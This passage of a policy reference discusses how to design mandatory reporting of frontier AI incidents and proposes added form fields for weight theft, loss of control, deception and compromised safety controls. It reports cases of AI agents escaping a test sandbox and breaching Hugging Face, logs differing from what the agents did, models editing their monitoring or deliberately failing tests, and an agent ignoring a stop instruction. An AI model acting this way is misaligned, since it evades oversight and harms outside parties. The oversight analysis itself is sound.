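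| 5. Harm | Has a recognised type of harm occurred (5a), and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5) (5b)? | If severe, escalate when criterion 6 also applies |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containment need international coordination? | Without severe harm, may lead to an alert |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Counts towards escalation |
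| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? | If so, alert |

"Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The framework is therefore mainly for sorting incidents that an authority already knows about, but a legislature could turn criterion 3 into a reporting trigger with little rewriting.

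Gomez and colleagues modelled that criterion on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. They argue that acting before harm occurs is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Weight theft clearly meets the conditions about time and visibility. The likelihood of severe harm is much harder to establish, but with a fixed list the developer doesn't have to estimate it for each theft.

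A hacker's theft of model weights might not count as something AI caused, a problem that the word "involvement" in the EU code also raises. A strict assessor would then discard the theft at criterion 1 and never reach criterion 3, which explicitly covers it. Putting criterion 3 first would solve this.

Gomez and colleagues left out intent because assessors can rarely establish it early, and because health authorities must respond to an outbreak whether or not it was deliberate. This helps with deceptive models, since an authority could act on a falsified log before establishing why the model falsified it. However, deception isn't on the list for immediate escalation, so a model that misled its developer without escaping control or harming anyone would probably have to qualify as a near miss.

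### Ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents, asking which criterion would have applied and what evidence was available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
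| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised deepfakes | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Neither immediate escalation nor severe harm |
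| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not in the causal chain |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
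| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. None of the ten cases was a theft of weights, so the tests did not directly cover that part of criterion 3. The coding agent was the only case chosen to represent loss of control, and it led only to an alert, even though loss of developer control is grounds for immediate escalation. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or its underlying model, so it is hard to tell whether any developer had lost control of it. Gomez and colleagues themselves judged which results were correct, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

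The Moltbook case shows how the criteria handle potential harm. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the realised harm at level 2 or 3, but thought it could have reached level 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the weakness. A form that recorded only realised harm would have made the incident look like a fairly minor leak.

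The results for deepfakes and psychological harm are less clear. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases met the severity criterion when they assessed the individual events together, but elsewhere they report that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Their severity scale evidently needs more work before an authority could rely on it.

They criticise both the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 for usually requiring reports only after harm has happened. They describe SB 53 as slightly broader than it is, because they include property damage among the outcomes that make a theft of model weights reportable.

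### Reports about what an authority doesn't know

Arnold and Llerena propose deciding which events must be reported based on what the government or the public would learn. A developer would report an event if it was unexpected, showed advanced capabilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or revealed a failure of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but other events could require one too. They argue that the law should at least cover model theft and loss of control, even when nobody is harmed.

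The intrusion into Hugging Face would meet all three of their tests, and nobody would have to decide first whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. But the word "unexpected" is a weakness, because a company that had predicted cheating in its own safety documents could argue that another case was expected, while a less careful company would have more to report. Arnold and Llerena want to give an agency the power to refine the trigger, partly because events that are surprising now may become familiar and less worth reporting.

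Arnold and Llerena would also require more detailed reports. Their questions include what instructions and incentives the model had, how hard it was to stop, whether any harm is continuing, and when the company plans to restart its tests. An agency can't foresee every question, so they also want it to have investigative powers.

A trigger is only part of a reporting system. Wei and Heim identify seven design choices:

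- whether the goal is to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable
- who submits and receives reports
- whether the system covers safety, rights or security incidents
- how far the risk must have developed, from a hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what the recipient does with the reports

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim find that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because people are less candid with an agency that can fine them. They suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems. For frontier AI, these could be a mandatory channel for reporting stolen weights and loss of control, and a protected voluntary one for puzzling behaviour that an engineer thinks others should know about. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary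 programmes for different groups, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026, a month after announcing its models' role in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI defined these as behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data.

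The word "could" means that harm need not have occurred, and the definition is much more concrete than "catastrophic risk". But it covers only attacks on outsiders. It wouldn't cover a model that deceived its developer or tampered with the developer's own monitoring, or a hacker who stole the developer's weights. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, which might prevent some thefts but wouldn't make them reportable.

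A duty to monitor could still be as useful as a wider reporting trigger. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that time.

The request drew suspicion because OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the objection that stricter rules would protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and caused great cost and delay. The objection is stronger against mandatory monitoring than against reporting, since a short report takes little work. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, mocked parts of the company's post but welcomed the specific request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release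 is still new to policymakers.

### California's order and recommendations

The Legislature was in the last days of its session when OpenAI made its request. On 18 September, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. The order didn't require the agency to consider a similar change for stolen weights. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session.

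The Governor of California announced the recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement lists expanded incident reporting alongside mandatory safety standards, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The list doesn't specify which events would become reportable.

The first reactions were favourable. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which also carries Arnold and Llerena's article, called the incident reporting part "very close to what I would've recommended". This was a quick first impression, and he added that much depends on the details of the legislative text. His caution is sensible, because SB 53 changed a lot in its last weeks.

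AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, supported treating any company that invests heavily in AI research as a large developer, whatever its revenue. This could close the gap that lets a start-up with a frontier model avoid penalties for failing to report an incident. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the Legislature, starting in January, on a law that includes "full incident reporting".

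### Congress and the White House accord

Federal proposals are less specific. *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026) describes a September call by House members from both parties for immediate legislation after the Hugging Face intrusion. Such a call does not yet define which events would have to be reported.

The White House chose voluntary commitments instead. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the industry over regulating it when the White House announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September. According to Reuters, the White House said in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors may uncover incidents, but a voluntary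 accord can't legally require companies to report them.

### One broken restriction under each proposal

Suppose a developer tests a model by asking it to fix a software bug using only the files in one folder. The model opens a file elsewhere on the same machine because it might contain the answer. A monitoring program stops the run a second later. The model hid nothing, and the event affected nobody outside the company.

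Events like this could be very common. Anthropic's widened search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. If one in a million contained a broken restriction of this kind, Anthropic alone would have about 481 cases. That rate is invented, but it allows a comparison between the triggers.

| Trigger | The broken restriction | Reports from 481 such events | The invented theft of weights |
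|---|---|---|---|
| California's current act | Not reportable | None | Not reportable until someone is hurt |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Alert if other systems share the weakness | None, or about one for each shared cause | Escalate, unless criterion 1 removes it |
| Arnold and Llerena's proposal | Reportable on a broad reading | Up to 481, or a few if the company can combine them | Reportable |
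| OpenAI's definition | Not covered | None | Not covered |
| Newsom's September order | Probably not a loss of control | None, unless the new definition includes brief lapses | Not mentioned |

Arnold and Llerena's trigger gives the widest range of possible report counts because "failure of safety or security" is ambiguous. The folder restriction failed, but the monitoring program worked. If the law covers every failed restriction, the company has 481 events to report. If it covers only cases where the safeguards as a whole failed to contain the model, the company may have none to report, or perhaps only the first, which might have been a surprise.

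The number of reports a trigger generates is a poor measure of its usefulness. OpenAI's definition and Newsom's order both respond to recent attacks by models on other companies, and both would generate few reports about minor lapses. But an authority would not learn of the theft under either one, and the theft is far more dangerous than any of the 481 events.

### The argument over too many reports

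Too many reports would waste engineers' time and could hide the few that matter. Unclear definitions make this worse, because a cautious company will report anything that might qualify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed governance framework for relying on terms such as "loss of control" that have no agreed method of evaluation. It compares the term "critical safety incident" with the definition of a reportable incident under the 2022 federal law on cyber incident reports, a definition that is still not settled after four years.

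This objection is weak against requiring reports of stolen weights, since such thefts are probably rare and fairly easy to define. A state office could also manage reports about attacks on outsiders. California's November announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The objection is much stronger for minor misbehaviour inside a company, where nobody knows how many events there would be.

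Tiered requirements could keep the number of reports down. Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports for a wide range of events and more demanding reports for narrower categories. A company could report a theft at once and include violations of folder restrictions in a periodic summary. Companies could also combine related events in one report, as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to do for technology incidents with the same root cause.

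Gomez and colleagues suggest another method for ongoing harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A report for each person would be useless, so a company would report an abnormal change in the rate. The same method could work for broken restrictions. For example, a developer that normally sees 40 cases a month would report a jump to 400, which might be the first sign that a new model behaves differently. But each developer would choose its own baseline unless the authority set common definitions first.

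The office that receives incident reports has to decide which to read first, however well the law filters events. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats this sorting as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report was written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by a group whose lead writer was Scott Singer. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which rules will work. On that view, an office that can't sort the reports it receives gains little from a law that covers more kinds of events. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

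Gomez and colleagues' criteria could help with this task. An official could prioritize weight thefts and loss of control, group events with a common cause, and then look for near misses that might affect other developers. California's four required fields may not provide enough information to do this.

### Testing, confidentiality and overlapping duties

A company that must report what its tests reveal has a reason to run fewer tests, or easier ones. California's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception partly addresses this problem, but it also excludes much of the evidence. Arnold and Llerena would instead set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid a report by not looking for problems. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would help for the same reason. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some findings.

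Reporting can also distract engineers who are still trying to stop a model or trace a thief. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice at the start, and a full report once the company has resolved the incident or when officials ask for it. After a theft, the company could send a single sentence saying that the weights of a named model had left its network. For less urgent events, they favour periodic reports. METR also prefers these, because a deadline tied to a model's release encourages companies to rush their assessments.

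Companies' fears about confidentiality are fairly easy to address. If the Legislature added thefts of model weights that harm no one to the definition of a critical safety incident, California's existing public-records exemption would cover reports of those thefts too. A developer would then be safer reporting a theft than it is volunteering the same information now.

Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments. They expect the federal government to lead when an incident threatens national security, and it can't act on a report that a state office doesn't share. They also note that the EU AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. The AI Office could therefore pass on a warning about an American developer's stolen model, if the two governments had agreed on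 how to protect it.

Overlapping duties are a burden for a developer that must report the same theft to California, New York, Illinois, the EU and perhaps a federal cybersecurity agency. SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, which would spare companies some paperwork. But according to Counsel Stack's copy of the act, the federal rule doesn't have to require a report to California, so the state could then learn of a theft from a Californian company only if federal officials shared the report.

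## How to enter these events in a harm-based form

A developer that reports one theft to several authorities has to fill in several forms, many of them mainly about harm. If each company decides for itself how to fill them in, two identical thefts can end up looking like different events. A mapping would prevent this by specifying which field and value to use for each part of an event. The mapping below is this reference's own analysis. No authority has adopted it, and some of the choices are debatable.

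### Four kinds of event in seven common fields

The OECD form has a version of the first six fields in the table. The seventh, status, comes from the European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, on which a company marks its report as initial, follow-up, final, or initial and final combined. The table assumes that the developer files the report, an outsider stole the weights, and nobody else has been harmed yet.

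| Field | Weight theft | Loss of control | Deception | Compromised safety control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Model | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Harm type | Fits as potential harm | Fits as potential harm | No place | Fits as potential harm |
| Severity | Fits as potential harm | Fits as potential harm | Fits as potential harm | Fits as potential harm |
| Affected party | No place | Fits as potential harm | No place | No place |
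| Causal link | No place | Fits | No place | Fits |
| Status | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Of these events, loss of control fits a harm-based form best, because investigators can trace what the model did and the company can usually name the owners of the systems it reached.

Of these events, deception is the hardest to enter in a harm-based form. A model that secretly edits its own monitoring program could go on to cause almost any kind of harm, or none. With a missing pathogen filter, a company can say what kind of harm might follow, because the filter was meant to prevent it. There are exceptions, such as a model that deliberately fails a hacking test, where the obvious danger is a cyberattack.

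None of the OECD's choices for the causal link clearly describes theft or deception. The reporter can choose "other" for both, but an authority that counts the answers would then count thefts and deceptions together. A compromised control fits one of the choices if a software fault or a human error caused it, but sabotage by an intruder would also have to go under "other".

The model field can be filled in only because the developer is reporting. When Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, it still didn't know which model had attacked it, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). If it had filed a report as the victim then, it would have had to leave that field empty.

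### What incident databases record about events without harm

The AI Incident Database separates "incidents" from "issues". Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a role, and an issue as an alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

An event counts as near harm here only if something independent of the AI system prevented the harm. A robot behaving dangerously until a worker cuts the power is near harm, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually isn't. The false homicide tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably qualify, because the police website's spam filter stopped it. A case where the developer's own monitoring caught a model that had tampered with its records might not, although the developer would have just as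 much reason to worry about the model.

A theft of weights that nobody has used yet would probably be classed as an issue rather than an incident. Atherton and McGregor count damage to intangible property as harm, but they also require the AI to have helped cause the harm, and an AI company's involvement isn't enough. The AI Incident Database also treats unexploited weaknesses as issues. One of its examples is research showing that small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning software. Only incident records have fields for the developer, the deployer and the harmed party, so an issue's entry is much less structured.

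The AI Incident Database accepts some failed attempts. For example, its Incident 1542 concerns an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite an instruction to stop.

Annotators have found it hard to separate harm from near misses. An older set of labels in the AI Incident Database included the question "Harm nearly missed?" Annotators answered "harm caused" for 41 incidents, "near miss" for 15 and "unclear/unknown" for 44. CSET's newer set distinguishes tangible harm that has occurred from imminent and non-imminent harm, according to the AI Incident Database. It also records whether the event was a developer's test and whether the conditions were controlled or close to real use, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*. This information would be useful for frontier models, since many of the known incidents began as tests.

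The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Hugging Face intrusion, *Incident 1604*, with 12 source documents attached. The entry lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties. No field covers the escape from the sandbox or the time it took anyone to notice, so the editors put a chronology in free-text notes. The notes are easy to follow, but a researcher couldn't use them to calculate how long such intrusions usually go unnoticed.

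The OECD's monitor has at least five entries that cover the intrusion, and they don't all list the same harms. The first, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is labelled "AI incident" and lists economic and reputational harm. Its explanation also describes a disruption of critical infrastructure, which is missing from its list of harm types. A week later, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) listed a further type, harm to human or fundamental rights.

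Later OECD entries combine the intrusion with other events. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) includes escapes by models from Meta and Anthropic, and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) includes the takeover of the German website. Another OECD entry, *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), appears to describe the same intrusion but classifies it as a hazard because "no harm or incident has occurred", although the entry's own summary mentions operational disruption at Hugging Face.

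The monitor's method explains much of this. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models classify news articles as describing an incident, a hazard or neither, and the most common answer among an event's articles becomes its label. A language model then fills in the harm type and other details from three of the articles. Articles that appear more than four days after the monitor first registers an event are likely to become a separate entry. The intrusion stayed in the news for months, so duplicates were almost inevitable. The OECD warns that the entries don't represent its official views, but anyone counting them would still get five events instead of one.

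The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker now has 13 categories of harm instead of ten. Its lowest rating, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader who sees only the rating can't tell a trivial injury from no injury.

Newer schemas help only partly. Agarwal and Nene found that neither the AI Incident Database nor the AIAAIC Repository, another large collection, had basic fields for severity or cause. They added both fields to their own form, but that form is also based on harm.

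### Four ways to complete the form

Judging by these databases, there are three ways to report an event that has caused no harm: enter "no harm", enter the event as a hazard and state the harm it could cause, or count the developer or the breached company as the victim. A fourth way is to add a separate group of fields to the form. The shortest ordinary deadline in the laws discussed earlier is 72 hours, and the European code allows five days to report a theft of model weights.

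| Method | Can a reader recover the event? | Do harm statistics stay comparable? | Can a reporter finish by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter "no harm" | Only from the description | Not if the authority codes it as 0 | Yes |
| Enter a hazard with its potential harm | Partly | Only if the authority counts hazards separately | Yes, but the severity may be a guess |
| Count the developer or the breached company as the victim | Partly | No, because harm to property rises | Usually, though estimating the loss may take longer |
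| Add a separate group of fields | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the form accepts "unknown" |

Entering "no harm" for the theft of a dangerous model, even if it is accurate on the day of the report, makes the theft look the same as a false alarm in every field except the description.

It can also distort averages. Suppose an authority rates severity from 0 to 5 and has records of 80 incidents with a mean severity of 3. It then adds 20 thefts, deceptions and similar events that have hurt nobody, and codes each of them as 0. The new mean is:

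(80 × 3 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 2.4

The mean has fallen by a fifth, although no incident became milder. If companies reported 40 such events instead of 20, the mean would fall to 2.0, and more open reporting would look like an improvement in safety. Starting the scale at 1, as the MIT tracker does, reduces the problem but does not remove it. With the 20 events coded as 1, the mean would still fall to 2.6.

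The authority can avoid this by leaving realised severity blank for the 20 events, calculating the mean from the other 80 and publishing the two counts separately. The database would need to distinguish a blank that means "no harm so far" from one that means "nobody knows".

Entering potential harm in the same column creates the opposite problem. If each of the 20 events had a potential severity of 5, the mean would rise to 3.4. The OECD's severity field avoids this by giving hazards their own values, but its harm type field doesn't. The monitor's Codex entry is labelled a hazard but lists economic harm, so anyone who counted harm types without checking the label would include a harm that, according to the entry, hasn't happened.

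This method also requires a forecast within a few days. After a theft, the developer may know roughly what the model could do from its own tests, but not what the thieves want. After a deception, the developer may have to guess even the type of harm.

Counting a company as the victim makes sense when the company was actually harmed. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside specialists, which are ordinary consequences of a break-in. For a theft of weights, counting the developer as the victim leaves out the danger to everyone else and also changes the statistics. If 20 of 80 incidents involved harm to property, adding 20 events recorded as property harm to the developer raises the share from 25% to 40%.

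One valuable model could also distort the financial totals. If a developer valued its stolen weights at $2 billion, that theft might exceed all the other losses in the database that year combined, although nobody outside the company had lost anything. The method barely works for deception, because a company whose model misled it hasn't clearly suffered any of the listed harms.

Recording these events in a separate group of fields solves most of these problems, because the harm fields are then used only for harm. The main drawback is a longer form, though only developers reporting one of the four kinds of event would need to see the extra questions. The method also depends on accepting incomplete answers, as the European code already does.

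The best approach is probably to combine the separate fields with the OECD's hazard values. A developer reporting a theft would choose "hazard" or "serious hazard" under severity. Harm type is mandatory on the OECD form, so the developer would choose "other" there and write "none known", with the date. The potential harm would go in the separate fields, so that readers don't mistake it for harm that has happened. If an event has already hurt someone, the developer would complete the harm fields as usual and fill in the separate fields too.

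### Ten added fields

The group of fields needs to be small enough for an engineer to complete during an emergency. Every field should accept "unknown", and every answer should be dated, because many will change.

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| 1. Kind of event | Weight theft; loss of control; deception; compromised safety control (choose all that apply) |
| 2. Asset or control affected | Weights (complete or partial; usable or not); filter; monitoring; isolation; access restriction; other |
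| 3. Setting | Storage; training; isolated test; test with outside access; internal use; public release |
| 4. Detection delay | Number of days from the start of the event until the developer noticed it |
| 5. Containment | Contained; partly contained; not contained |
| 6. Reversibility | Reversible; partly reversible; irreversible |
| 7. Signs of concealment by the model | Record differs from what happened; false statement to a supervisor; hidden or mislabelled change; none found; not yet checked; not applicable |
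| 8. Reach outside the developer | None; outside systems or accounts (give the number); outsiders hold a copy; general public |
| 9. Potential harm | Harm type; range of severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic); low, medium or high confidence; reason |
| 10. Later harm report | Reference number; none so far |

The first field allows several answers because one event can belong to several kinds. An authority that publishes totals for each kind should therefore also publish the number of events, which will be smaller than the sum of those totals.

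The OECD's field for actions taken doesn't necessarily show whether an incident was contained, because a company can take many actions without containing anything. After the hypothetical theft, replacing every password would protect the remaining files but do nothing about the stolen copy.

Gomez and colleagues use four steps to assess whether an event is reversible: whether anyone can contain it, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its previous state. The added group gives containment its own field because an authority needs to know about containment first. The reversibility field covers the other three steps. A developer might restore a disabled filter in an hour, but it can't make people forget dangerous instructions they read while the filter was off.

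The concealment field records observable signs of concealment rather than intent. "None found" and "not yet checked" have to be separate answers. Otherwise, a company that hadn't checked its model's records could give the same answer as one that had checked them all and found nothing.

The entry for potential harm gives a range and a confidence rating because nobody knows enough to give a single number. The reason for the estimate matters as much as the estimate itself, because an authority can check a statement like "The model passed our test for attacking industrial software" but can't check "medium risk".

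A company could use these fields before any authority adopts them. According to Perset and colleagues, the OECD form ends with an open field for additional information, where the ten answers would fit. They would also fit in the plain statement that California requires, or in the European template's account of the chain of events.

### Two completed records

The record of the invented theft below contains what the company might know on day 3, before the European deadline. The record of the Hugging Face intrusion uses facts that were public by the end of August 2026. The ratings of potential harm are illustrative.

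| Field | Invented theft, day 3 | Hugging Face intrusion, end of August |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The weekend before day 0 | 8 to 20 July; Hugging Face compromised from 11 to 13 July |
| Model | The company's newest model, with its version number | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Harm type | Other: none known on day 3 | Economic/property |
| Severity | Serious hazard | Incident |
| Affected party | None known outside the company | Hugging Face; holders of accounts that the agents used |
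| Causal link | Other: outsiders stole the model | Direct cause |
| Status | Initial | Follow-up |
| 1. Kind of event | Weight theft | Loss of control; compromised safety control; deception |
| 2. Asset or control affected | Weights; unknown whether complete or usable | Isolation and network restrictions |
| 3. Setting | Storage | Isolated test |
| 4. Detection delay | One to two days | 11 days, from 8 to 19 July |
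| 5. Containment | Not contained | Contained |
| 6. Reversibility | Irreversible | Partly reversible |
| 7. Signs of concealment by the model | Not applicable | Some records differ from what the agents did |
| 8. Reach outside the developer | Outsiders hold a copy | Hugging Face and four accounts on four other services |
| 9. Potential harm | Physical harm and disruption of infrastructure; 3 to 5; low confidence; the model did very well in tests on industrial software | Economic/property; 3 to 4; low confidence; the agents had administrator-level access to part of a platform that many companies use |
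| 10. Later harm report | None so far | None so far |

The harm fields of the theft record are nearly empty, but an official could still see from fields 5, 8 and 9 that the matter is urgent. The company could complete the record within three days because the hardest questions accept "unknown" or a range.

On day 200, the police link the stolen copy to the attack that burned a factory worker. The company would then file a separate injury report and enter its reference number in field 10 of the theft report. The theft would keep its original severity, because changing it to "serious incident" as well would lead the authority to count two serious incidents for one injured worker. Linking the two reports would also help researchers work out how often reported thefts lead to harm and how long that takes, which they can't yet do for frontier models with any existing database.

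The incident in the Hugging Face record is only partly reversible because the agents copied some material. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but it can't be certain that no copy of its private code remains. According to OpenAI, one agent also copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

The Hugging Face record would have looked different on 25 July, five days after OpenAI linked its tests to the intrusion. Under concealment, OpenAI might have answered "not yet checked". It published the number of outside accounts three days later. It might also have entered "contained" in good faith, because it had stopped all training and use of the research model. But it later identified another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. With dated answers, an authority could see that the company's understanding had changed and wouldn't have to assume that the first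 report was careless.

### What a mapping loses

Any mapping of an incident to form fields loses some detail. The Hugging Face record starts on 8 July, when the agents got past the sandbox in the days before the attack. Agents had already reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and counting from that date to the July alert would give a detection delay of 54 days. But a team inside OpenAI noticed some of that access at about the time it happened, so one could also argue that the delay was close to zero and the failure was in the response. A single number can't record both interpretations, so the form would still need a written chronology.

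Potential harm is still a judgement, even when a company gives a range and a reason for it. Two companies that lose similar models could rate the danger differently, and each has an incentive to rate it low. An authority could limit this by publishing worked examples, or by having its own staff assign the ratings from the companies' evidence. It should still not average potential severity across companies, at least until it knows they use the scale in the same way.

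The mapping also provides no common measure of severity for events with and without harm. An authority can compare ten injuries with twelve, and perhaps one stolen model with another, but it can't tell from the form whether a theft that has hurt nobody is worse than an accident that broke someone's leg. An official with limited staff would still have to decide which to investigate first.

Converting the full record back to an older form loses more information. Suppose a national authority reports to an international database that has only the OECD's fields. A stolen model and a pathogen filter that an intruder switched off could both be entered as "serious hazard", with "other" for the harm type and the causal link. Nobody could reconstruct the ten answers from those values. The authority would therefore have to send the added group with the converted record, or at least keep it and include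 a reference number so that recipients can request it.
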